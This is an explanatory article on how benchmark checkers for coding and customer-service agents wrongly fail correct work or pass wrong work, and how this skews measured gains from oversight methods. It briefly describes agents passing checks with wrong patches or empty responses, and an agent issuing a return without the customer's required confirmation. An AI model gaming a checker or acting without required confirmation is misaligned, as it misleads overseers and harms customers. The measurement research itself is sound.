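# When benchmark checkers err more on hard tasks: how this distorts measured gains from AI oversight

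## What an oversight experiment measures, and what the checker contributes

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot easily judge. For example, someone who does not program may have to decide whether an AI system has repaired a program correctly. The reward signals that train AI systems depend on many such judgements. Researchers have proposed aids such as having a second AI system criticise the work, or having two systems argue over it before a judge. An *oversight method* is any procedure meant to improve these judgements, or the work an AI system does under them, and the *overseer* is the person or model who judges. An experiment on an oversight method compares results with and without it, and somebody has to know which judgements were right.

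That condition is hard to meet. Oversight matters most on tasks where nobody can establish whether the work is right, but nobody can score an experiment on those tasks. In a post on the forum LessWrong, juan v concludes that researchers cannot study the problem directly on the tasks they care about and have to use substitutes. A good substitute is hard for the overseer but has an outcome that someone else can establish. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, also describes the need for measurable tasks on which expertise, cost or time limits what human evaluators can do.

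### Sandwiching

The usual way to build a substitute is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave it an early trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it or use any other oversight method, but they may not use help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts judge how well the non-experts did only at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that the experts can catch their mistakes.

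Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and let the existing answer key stand in for the experts, a shortcut that later experiments have taken much further. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from school to professional level, participants working alone got 57% right, the model with its best prompting got 66%, and participants who could chat with the model got 75%. Published estimates put experts at 90%. The gain from assistance was 18 percentage points, which depends on the answer key as well as on the participants. Where the key is wrong, a participant who finds the correct answer counts as mistaken.

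AI systems now do work quite unlike answering multiple-choice questions. An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, editing files or operating other software. An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task, including everything the agent did and left behind. No answer key can list every good repair to a program, but experts can still mark the work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts steer a model on software work, and an expert evaluates the final document against what the user intended. However, few teams could pay programmers to study as many cases as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which tested AI judges on 8,750 combinations of agent and coding task.

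Quick reading is a poor way to judge code changes. In *AutoRefine* (2026), two teams of engineers spent about five minutes on each of 56 tasks, seeing only a title, a summary and the code change. Of the 56 changes, 36 had failed hidden tests. One team marked 3 of those 36 as incorrect, and the other marked 4. The sample favoured failures that an AI model couldn't explain from the code alone, so engineers would probably do better on an ordinary batch. Still, a researcher who wants thousands of verdicts has good reason to prefer a benchmark's *checker*, the program or fixed procedure that marks each episode as pass or fail.

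### How a checker reaches its verdict

Most of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench and its offshoots. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the marking works. Each task starts from an issue, a problem report that someone filed with an open-source Python project and that its developers later resolved. In one issue, a user of SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code. It submits its changes to the code as a patch, without seeing the tests used to mark it.

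The checker then runs two sets of tests on the patched code. The first set comes from the developers' fix and contains tests that failed before that fix and passed after it. For `kernS`, the new test calls the function on the reported input and compares the result with `2*x/(x-1)`. The second set contains regression tests, which passed both before and after the developers' fix and so check whether the agent has broken something that used to work. The episode passes if every test passes.

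This procedure never compares the patch with the wording of the issue. That does no harm for `kernS`, because the test repeats the user's own example. It does cause a problem in a task from the original SWE-bench, in which a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, asks why a function ignores its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning in the exact words they chose after a discussion the agent cannot see. An agent that made the setting work would fail the test, even though it would arguably have resolved the issue. A test like this, which requires a detail that the task never states, is an *overspecified test*. A *low-coverage test* instead leaves part of the requested behaviour unchecked.

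When the agent's job is to operate other software, the checker often inspects a database instead. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has the agent handle customer service for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with a language model playing the customer. In one shop task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. The agent talks to her, consults the shop's written policy and calls functions that read or change the shop's records. When the conversation ends, the checker compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. In this task the only such action is returning the water bottle. The checker also searches the agent's messages for the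 two amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". The episode passes only if both checks succeed.

This works only if the task has a single right final state. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions to allow only one, and they ran each shop task more than 40 times and rechecked those on which the agent rarely or never succeeded. If this screening misses a second acceptable state, every agent that reaches it is marked as failing. Yao and colleagues also concede that an agent may pass without succeeding. For example, an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it breaks the shop's policy but still leaves the right database behind. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that τ-bench supports separate checks on actions and communication, but that the main score of most tasks leaves them out. Researchers nonetheless tend to take the verdict at face value. *Counsel* (2026), for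 example, describes the method as an objective measurement of whether the agent fulfilled the user's request.

That description assumes that a positive verdict and real success at the task always go together. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this property *outcome validity* in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They checked ten popular agent benchmarks for it and found flaws in seven.

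### Two places where the verdict enters

In some oversight experiments, the overseer judges existing episodes. The researcher counts how often its judgements agree with the checker's verdicts, with and without the oversight method. We call this the *judging design*. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, applied it to single answers instead of agent episodes. A weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems, and a critic improved the weaker model's judgements in three of five pairings. They chose their problem sets after finding that most available benchmarks were saturated or noisily labelled.

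*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies the design to code written by agents. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer inspect code before it is merged. Three Claude models reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and a stricter set of tests determined whether each was labeled "wrong" or "correct". After rechecking, the researchers changed 11 of the 90 labels. Eight went from wrong to correct, seven of them because the failing test checked an implementation detail that the issue does not specify.

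By the corrected labels, Opus, the strongest model, accepted 45% of the wrong patches when reviewing at high effort and 67% at low effort. Across all 55 patches still labelled wrong, the advantage of high effort had statistical support for Opus and Haiku but not for Sonnet. However, an AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55, the issue may not require what the failing test checks. Without those 32, the advantage had statistical support for none of the three models. The gain may have come from contestable labels, or 23 wrong patches may be too few to show a real difference.

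In the *pass-rate design*, oversight happens earlier, while the agent is working. The researcher compares the share of episodes the checker passes with and without the oversight method. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an auditor inspects the state of the computer after each stage of a task, using read-only tools, and a manager plans the next stage from the auditor's report. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the pass rate of the model Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. The harness also changes how the agent divides up its work, so the audit may not account for all of the 7.5-point gain. Oversight can also take the form of selection, as in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), where an agent makes several attempts at a desktop task and a judge chooses among them.

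The effect of a wrong verdict from the checker depends on the design. In the judging design, the overseer does not affect the episodes, and a wrong verdict makes a correct judgement look like a mistake. In the pass-rate design, oversight changes the episodes themselves, and a wrong verdict causes a success to be counted as a failure or a failure as a success.

### Errors, bands and gains

The *true outcome* of an episode is whether the attempt met the task as stated, regardless of the checker's verdict. Researchers can only approximate it, at best with an *adjudicated outcome*, which experts reach by carefully reviewing each episode. A *false fail* is a correct attempt that the checker marks as failed, as would happen to a sound scikit-learn repair that lacked the warning. A *false pass* is a wrong attempt that the checker marks as passed, such as the return that Mei Davis never confirmed.

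Either error may be more common on some tasks than on others. A *difficulty band*, d, is a group of tasks of similar difficulty, and three quantities describe it:

- w_d is the band's share of all episodes.
- β_d is the rate of false fails among the correct attempts in the band.
- α_d is the rate of false passes among the wrong attempts in the band.

The false-fail rate is a share of correct episodes and the false-pass rate is a share of incorrect ones, so the number of each error changes as agents improve, even if the rates stay the same. Suppose a band of hard tasks has 100 episodes, 20 of them correct, and both error rates are 10%. The checker then produces 2 false fails and 8 false passes. If agents improve until 80 episodes are correct, the same rates give 8 false fails and 2 false passes.

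The *true gain* from an oversight method is the improvement scored against true outcomes, and the *measured gain* is the improvement scored against checker verdicts. Y is the true outcome (1 if the attempt is correct), C is the checker's verdict (1 if pass), and V is the overseer's judgement (1 if judged correct). The subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the method, and P is the share of episodes.

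| Design | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | P(V₁ = Y) − P(V₀ = Y) | P(V₁ = C) − P(V₀ = C) |
| Pass-rate | P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1) | P(C₁ = 1) − P(C₀ = 1) |

If both conditions use the same mix of tasks, the overall gain in either design is the sum over all bands d of w_d times the gain in band d.

### What "difficult" means

Researchers sort tasks into difficulty bands in different ways, which do not always agree. One way is to estimate how long a person would need. For SWE-bench, OpenAI asked software developers how long it would take to decide on a solution and implement it, assuming the task itself had no defects. In SWE-bench Verified, the subset of 500 tasks that passed the developers' screening, 196 tasks were estimated to take under 15 minutes and 45 over an hour. With one episode per task, w_d is then 0.39 for the short tasks, 0.52 for those in between and 0.09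 for the long ones. The developers did not necessarily know the projects, but their estimates do not depend on the checker.

Another way to measure difficulty is to count how often agents fail. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* rates each coding issue by the number of other agents that solve it. This requires no extra data, but "solve" here means "pass the checker", so a task whose checker rejects correct work is rated as harder because of that error. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to treat consistent failure on easy tasks as a sign that the tasks may be impossible. The judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* accepted failed patches more often on issues that few other agents solved. Checker verdicts alone cannot show whether the judges were worse on hard issues or were right to accept some correct patches that the tests had wrongly failed.

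A task can also be difficult because its statement leaves out something the agent needs, or because it calls for an unusual solution. The SWE-bench annotators scored underspecification from 0 to 3, separately from working time. This is useful because a ten-minute repair can be nearly impossible to pass if the test requires wording that nobody outside the project could guess, while a repair that takes a day may have a complete description and fair tests. Difficulty bands used to measure checker error should preferably be based on ratings made without reference to checker verdicts, with underspecification recorded alongside.

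Oversight researchers most need results broken down by difficulty. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found no overall advantage for either of two simple oversight protocols, and they call for tests of whether performance scales as problems get harder and models more capable. A study that compares easy tasks with hard ones also picks up any difference in how the checker behaves on them, and audits of coding benchmarks suggest that checkers reject correct work more often on hard and underspecified tasks. If β_d and α_d were zero in every difficulty band, the measured gain would equal the true gain in each. We therefore need to work out how the measured gain changes when they are above zero and differ between bands.

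## How coding tests reject correct solutions, and why more often on hard tasks

SWE-bench and its offshoots use tests that developers wrote to confirm their own fixes, not to grade other people's. The builders of such benchmarks usually admit a task after checking that the developers' fix passes the tests and that the original code fails them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check proves only that some patch can pass. It cannot reveal a test that rejects other correct patches.

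### How a correct patch fails

In the issue for the task pylint-4551, a user asks for pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, to show the types declared for variables. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent gives the function another name or solves the problem without a new function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run, so the agent fails the task even if its diagrams are correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as an example of a test that enforces an implementation detail.

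Other tests check for work that the task does not mention. In sympy-18199, a user reports that `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed this and two other problems in the same function, and wrote tests for all three. The agent receives only the report about the missing solution. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

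A test can also accept only one of several reasonable results. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django, django-16667. A very large year in a date field causes an overflow error, and the agent has to stop the crash. The test requires the repaired function to return the string "0-0-0", but the issue does not specify a return value, and Django already handles other invalid dates by returning whatever the user submitted. A developer might sensibly do the same here, and that solution would fail the test even though it stops the crash.

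An agent can know what kind of change to make and still fail the test. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) discusses django-15869, in which the agent has to deprecate an old template filter. It can tell that it should issue a deprecation warning, which the agent in the scikit-learn task could not. But the test also checks the exact text of the warning, which the issue doesn't specify.

A human contributor would usually learn such details from the maintainers during review. The agent has no maintainers to ask, so it can pass only by making the same choice as the developers, whether by luck, by following the project's conventions or by remembering the original fix from its training data. If the surrounding code always names such functions in one way, an agent can work out the name by reading the code, so Zhang and colleagues do not count a test that relies on that name as an error.

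### Why larger changes leave more open

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the developers' fixes in this benchmark average 5 changed lines for tasks that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes, 14 lines for tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines for tasks of one to four hours. Changing five lines inside an existing function involves few choices that a test could check. A fifty-line change is more likely to add functions, arguments, error messages and special cases, and the programmer has to choose their names, wording and results. The issue seldom specifies all of these, because the person who wrote it was reporting a problem, not designing the solution.

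Because every test must pass, a single mismatch is enough to fail an episode. Suppose the tests depend on m details that the issue leaves open, and that a correct patch matches the developers' choice on each detail with probability q, independently of the others. The false-fail rate for that task is then

β = 1 − q^m

If a correct patch has a 90% chance of matching each open detail, the false-fail rate is 10% with one such detail, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

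Real choices are not independent, because an agent that follows the project's conventions will match many of them together. The issue for a large change may also specify more. So the formula gives a reason to expect β_d to rise with the size of the change, but evidence is needed to show that it does. A vague issue also raises m, even when the repair is short.

### OpenAI's three audits

When OpenAI screened SWE-bench in 2024, three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks, partly on whether its tests were fair. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* defines a score of 2 as tests that work but may miss some reasonable solutions, and a score of 3 as tests that are too narrow or too broad, or that look for something other than what the issue is about. OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three developers gave it a 2 or 3. By this rule, 61.1% of the tasks had potentially unfair tests and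 38.3% had underspecified issues. Counting other problems as well, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks.

That rule inflates the figures. If each developer had flagged 27% of the tasks at random, at least one of the three would have flagged 61% of them. The developers agreed only somewhat more often than chance. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. Alpha was about 0.2 for the clarity of the issues and 0.41 for the tests, below the paper's minimum of about 0.67 for reliable labels. The paper's own team rated 840 tasks from another collection over seven weeks and never reached that minimum either. OpenAI said the filter was probably too strict, but accepted this to be confident in the tasks that remained.

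Many overspecified tests still got through. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on its review of the 138 tasks, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details, as in pylint-4551. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the task did not describe, as in sympy-18199. Another 5.1% had other problems.

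Even if every task outside this audit were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) would be flawed. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated the share at 5% to 10%. They inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 invalid, by a standard they describe as deliberately strict on the tasks. Careful reviewers evidently disagree about what an agent could be expected to infer, so any one audit's percentage depends partly on who reviewed the tasks.

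OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

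Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so neither figure includes flaws that the filter missed. Besides overspecified tests, "broken" also covers misleading instructions and low-coverage tests, which make a task easier to pass.

### Finding overspecified tests and loosening them

Expert review costs too much to repeat for every benchmark, so Aggarwal and Hu used two language models as judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The judges were given only each task's description and its tests. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers on the project might write without seeing the tests or the original fix. A score of 3 means that the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as the exact text of a message, and a score of 4 means that they check how the fix is written. A task is flagged only if both judges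 give it a 3 or a 4.

To measure the judges' error rate, Aggarwal and Hu collected tasks already known to have overspecified or sound tests. The overspecified examples included tasks in which all three of OpenAI's annotators had faulted the tests but not the issue, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had since repaired because the tests were too narrow. The sound examples were tasks whose tests the annotators had cleared and that at least 90% of the 30 best submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had solved, with differing patches. After tuning the judges' instructions on some of these tasks, they ran the judges once on 206 others. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the sound tasks, so requiring the judges to agree removed most of its false alarms.

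The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%), even though SWE-Bench Pro's descriptions are longer and state many names, signatures and messages outright. Within SWE-bench Verified, the flag rate rose with the repair time that OpenAI's annotators had estimated, from 13% for tasks under 15 minutes to 25% for tasks of 15 minutes to an hour and 58% for tasks over an hour. The longest band contains only 45 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (43% to 71%), but it still lies entirely above the intervals for the two shorter bands.

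The flags came from judging text, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran the code. They took 2,186 patches from the 30 best submissions, covering 108 flagged tasks. Each patch had failed at least one test of the requested change but no regression test. They then instructed Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen only the test requirements that the task description leaves open. They gave it the judges' explanations but none of the agents' patches. A loosened set of tests counted only if the unrepaired code still failed it, and both the developers' fix and the patches that had passed the original tests passed it. The model produced valid versions for 93 tasks and declined for the other 15 because it assessed their tests as matching the description.

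Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests. In django-11790, for example, the agent must restore the `maxlength` attribute of the username field on a login form. The original test checks for the integer 255 in an internal setting. Some agents stored the text "255", as Django does elsewhere, which produces the same HTML. When the test was changed to check the HTML, 22 of 23 regraded patches passed.

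Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and instructed the model to loosen one requirement in each, whether or not it seemed unfair. Of the 417 failed patches for these tasks, 120 (29%) then passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120. In four of those five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so failing them was justified. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the failed patches passed.

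In a second comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 received no explanations from the judges and could decline to loosen the tests on any task. It declined on all 79 control tasks, but on the flagged tasks it loosened enough tests for 49% of the failed patches to pass. The model was also one of the two judges, though, so its decisions may partly repeat its earlier judgments.

The control shows that patches can pass loosened tests for the wrong reason, but not how many of the 1,331 did so. Subtracting the control's 29% from the 61% would not give the share of correct patches, because in the control the model had to remove a requirement that was probably fair, whereas on the flagged tasks it could concentrate on one that two judges had called arbitrary.

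For this reason Aggarwal and Hu treat the effect on agents' scores as an upper bound. If all 1,331 patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of them would change rank. But a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. In pylint-4661, a user wants pylint to keep its data in the standard location for program data, but the original test requires the cache directory, and none of the 30 submissions passed it. The loosened test accepts almost any absolute path that contains the name pylint. It correctly passes patches that use the location named in the issue, but it would also pass a patch that writes to `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue does not support.

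### Telling broken tasks from hard ones

Agents fail tasks with broken tests, so an audit of failed tasks will find many broken tests even if they are equally common on easy and hard tasks. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have tests that no reasonable patch can pass, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. If agents fail those 20 tasks and also 20 of the 80 sound ones, an audit of the 40 failed tasks would find half of them broken, compared with 20% in the whole benchmark. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% comes from an audit of this kind, as does Brand and Denain's 14 out of 40. The SWE-Bench Pro audit also used agents' failures in its filter.

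Zhang and colleagues found that flawed tests were much more common among hard tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two AI models compared every requirement in the tests with the issue, without knowing how often agents had solved the task. When either model flagged a requirement, coding agents wrote alternative repairs that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed only if its tests rejected such a repair, and 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) were flawed. Among the original tasks that the researchers sampled for training, 74% of those that a small model had never solved in eight attempts were flawed, compared with 20% of those it had sometimes solved.

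These verdicts look fairly sound. Two of the researchers, who did not know the verdicts, examined 45 suspect requirements and agreed that neither the issue nor the code settled 33 of them. But the study measures difficulty by how many times the small model passed, so a flawed test makes a task look harder by lowering that number. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the issue, the model passed 2.1 more times out of eight on average. In one case, a single extra sentence raised its passes from zero to seven.

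OpenAI's time estimates largely avoid the circularity of judging a task's difficulty by whether agents fail it. OpenAI told annotators to assume the task was clear, and the estimates did not use agents' results, so a test could not make a task count as long merely by failing agents. The rise in flag rates from 13% to 58% is therefore better evidence about difficulty than any audit of failed tasks.

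Annotators estimated how long each task would take after studying the developers' fix and the tests, and after judging whether the tests were fair, so a sprawling or peculiar test may have affected both the estimate and the fairness judgement. The estimates can also be far off. Brand and Denain report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers repair four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, and the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Random errors of this kind put tasks in the wrong time band and would tend to make a real difference between bands look smaller.

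More seriously, the AI judges may raise more false alarms on long tasks, where they have more test code to object to. The 4% false-alarm rate in the validation was measured on sound tasks that nearly every leading agent solves, so it may not hold for hard tasks. But the judges would have to be much worse on long tasks to explain the gap. If overspecified tests were no more common among tasks over an hour than among those under 15 minutes, and the judges caught 89% of them in both bands, they would have had to wrongly flag about 54% of the sound long tasks to flag 58% of long tasks overall.

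The 2024 screening allows another comparison that does not depend on AI judges. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) reports that 19.4% of the 1,699 screened tasks were estimated to take one to four hours and 2.8% more than four hours. That is about 377 tasks over an hour and 1,322 shorter ones. OpenAI put as many long tasks as possible into SWE-bench Verified and filled the remaining places at random from the shorter ones. Since 45 long tasks went in, about 45 must have survived the screening. In all, 31.7% of the 1,699 tasks survived, or about 539, which leaves about 494 survivors among the shorter tasks.

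| Estimated time | Screened | Survived | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 1,322 | 494 | 37% |
| Over 1 hour | 377 | 45 | 12% |

A long task was about a third as likely to pass screening as a shorter one. The shares of long and short tasks agree with OpenAI's statement that 77.8% of the tasks would take less than an hour. The least certain number is the 45 long tasks OpenAI included, because it might have left out others that had passed. For the two pass rates to be equal, about 120 long tasks would have had to pass, 75 more than OpenAI included. OpenAI has released the individual annotations, so a direct count can replace the estimate.

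The difference could also come from vague issues or other major problems, since the screening removed tasks for these too and the survival rates do not separate them from unfair tests. One objection from three annotators was enough to remove a task, which may have widened the gap further because a long change gives annotators more to disagree about.

Many short tasks were flawed too, and by the same arithmetic the screening removed 63% of short tasks. When OpenAI compared tasks within the same band of estimated time, agents solved a larger share in SWE-bench Verified than in SWE-bench. The rise was clearest in the two shortest bands, which contain most of the tasks, and it would not have occurred if the screening had only exchanged hard tasks for easy ones. An experimenter therefore cannot use short tasks as an error-free baseline for long ones.

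### From flagged tasks to false fails

An overspecified test may reject every correct attempt at a task or only an occasional unusual one, so a flagged task can still give the right verdict on most attempts. On average, the 30 submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied passed 31% of the flagged tasks. Nearly all of the submissions passed the four supposedly sound tasks that the judges flagged in the validation. The descriptions of those four tasks did leave open the choices that the judges named, but agents generally made the same choices as the developers.

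The regraded patches give a rough estimate of the false-fail rate. Across SWE-bench Verified, the 30 submissions passed the original tests 11,162 times, and another 1,331 patches passed only after the model loosened the tests. If all of these patches were correct and no other failing patch was, the checker rejected 1,331 of 12,493 correct attempts, or 11%. The share of tasks that the judges flagged was higher, at 23%.

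Aggarwal and Hu do not divide the 1,331 patches by estimated time, but these patches make up 55% of all the failed patches on flagged tasks. Applying that percentage to each band gives a rough value of β_d. In the longest band, the 26 flagged tasks received 780 attempts, of which 125 passed and 655 failed. If 55% of those failures were correct, 358 were false fails. The other 19 tasks contributed 388 passes, so β_d is 358 / (358 + 125 + 388), or 41%.

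| Estimated time | Tasks | Flagged | Attempts passing, flagged tasks | Attempts passing, other tasks | Rough β_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% | 5% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% | 11% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% | 41% |

The values in the last column are illustrative, not measured. They would be too high if many patches passed the loosened tests without being correct. If only half of those patches were correct, the three rates would fall to about 2%, 6% and 26%. The values would be too low if the checker also failed correct patches on unflagged tasks, or if many of the original passes were false passes. The rise from band to band also depends on failed patches on flagged tasks being about equally likely to be correct in each band. There is some indirect support for this. On flagged tasks where none of the 30 submissions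 had originally passed, 73% of regraded patches passed the loosened tests, compared with 69% on those where between 51% and 89% of submissions had passed. The support is indirect because these tasks are grouped by how often agents succeeded, not by how long a repair would take.

A proper estimate requires experts to judge individual episodes. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of this kind at Meta, using coding tasks from the company's own software. The checker was a language model that compared each agent's patch with the one Meta's developers had merged. Engineers examined 58 of its verdicts and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the checker had failed a patch on a task whose description omitted details that appeared in the developers' patch. So 9% of the examined verdicts were wrong, but even this figure is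 not a false-fail rate, because its denominator includes verdicts on incorrect patches. Calculating β_d would require the number of correct attempts in each difficulty band, and five errors are too few to divide between bands.

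## How checkers accept wrong solutions, and whether difficulty matters

An agent can also get a task wrong and still pass, usually because of a low-coverage test.

### How a wrong solution passes

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its function `PolyFit` fits a curve to pairs of values, x and y, and the issue asks for it to handle missing data in either. The developers' test covers only data in which both values are missing. An agent from IBM submitted a patch that deletes the missing values from x, separately deletes those from y, and raises an error if the two lists then differ in length. With four data points, the patch would behave as follows:

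| Missing values | Left in x | Left in y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y of the third point | 3 | 3 | Correct curve |
| x of the third point | 3 | 4 | Error |
| x of the second point, y of the third | 3 | 3 | Curve fitted to mismatched pairs |

The developers' test resembles the first row, so the patch passed. The patch failed when Yu and colleagues added a test for the second case. A correct repair would drop the whole data point whenever either value is missing.

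Badly chosen test inputs can also let wrong solutions pass. Zhu and colleagues mention the function relu(x), which returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise. If every test input is negative, a function that always returns zero will pass. They found that KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, overstated agents' success rate by 31 percentage points because its random tests had too little variety.

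Sometimes the project already has a test that would catch the mistake, but the checker doesn't run it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. In the task django-13279, the agent has to make Django use an older format for session data under a certain setting. A patch from the coding agent CodeStory passed the tests in the changed files but failed another Django test, apparently because the project's existing function for decoding the old format could not read the data the patched code wrote.

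The checker can also misread test results. SWE-bench looks up each test by name in a log. When a log entry ran over two lines, its software could record other text as the test's name. After correcting this, Yu and colleagues found 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the checker had passed.

Other checkers ignore one kind of mistake. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate evaluation program for each task. In one task, the agent processes customer transactions, and the evaluator compares five totals without checking which customer each transaction was assigned to, so a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. In another, the agent has to identify certain genes, and naming wrong ones doesn't lower its score.

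A checker that compares databases can pass an agent that does nothing when the right action is to change nothing. Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. By 2026 the problem remained in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the *Veritas* audit found 23 tasks on which doing nothing earns full marks.

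### How many passes are wrong

In March 2025, Wang and colleagues ran all of the developers' tests on 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed in SWE-bench Verified. They found that 68 of them (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' fix passes.

To find mistakes that no developer test catches, the researchers had a language model write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix give different results. It found such tests for 260 of the patches. A difference is not always an error, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the relevant behaviour.

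If 22 in 77 is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches were wrong. The developers' tests had caught another 23 that the model's tests missed, bringing the estimate to 97, or 11% of all passes. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the figure would be 31%. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from vague issues, which also make it hard to tell when a test is overspecified.

Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. In sympy-22714, a user creates a point with integer coordinates while SymPy's automatic evaluation is off, and gets an error that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. CodeStory's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. This removes the false error, but SymPy now accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

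In June 2025, *UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write extra tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose existing tests were insufficient. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the existing tests (16%) were wrong. OpenAI's annotators had cleared all 26 tasks the year before.

In a larger study, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (March 2026) had GPT-5 write tests for the lines of code connected with each fix. The model then wrote subtly wrong versions of the fix that still passed the original tests, and added a test to catch any that the new tests also missed. The finished tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The rejected patches were spread over 251 of the 500 tasks. The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

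Stricter tests can be overspecified. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and corrected the tests for 53 tasks, where they depended on details of the developers' fix. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 (15%) and the number of rank changes to 25.

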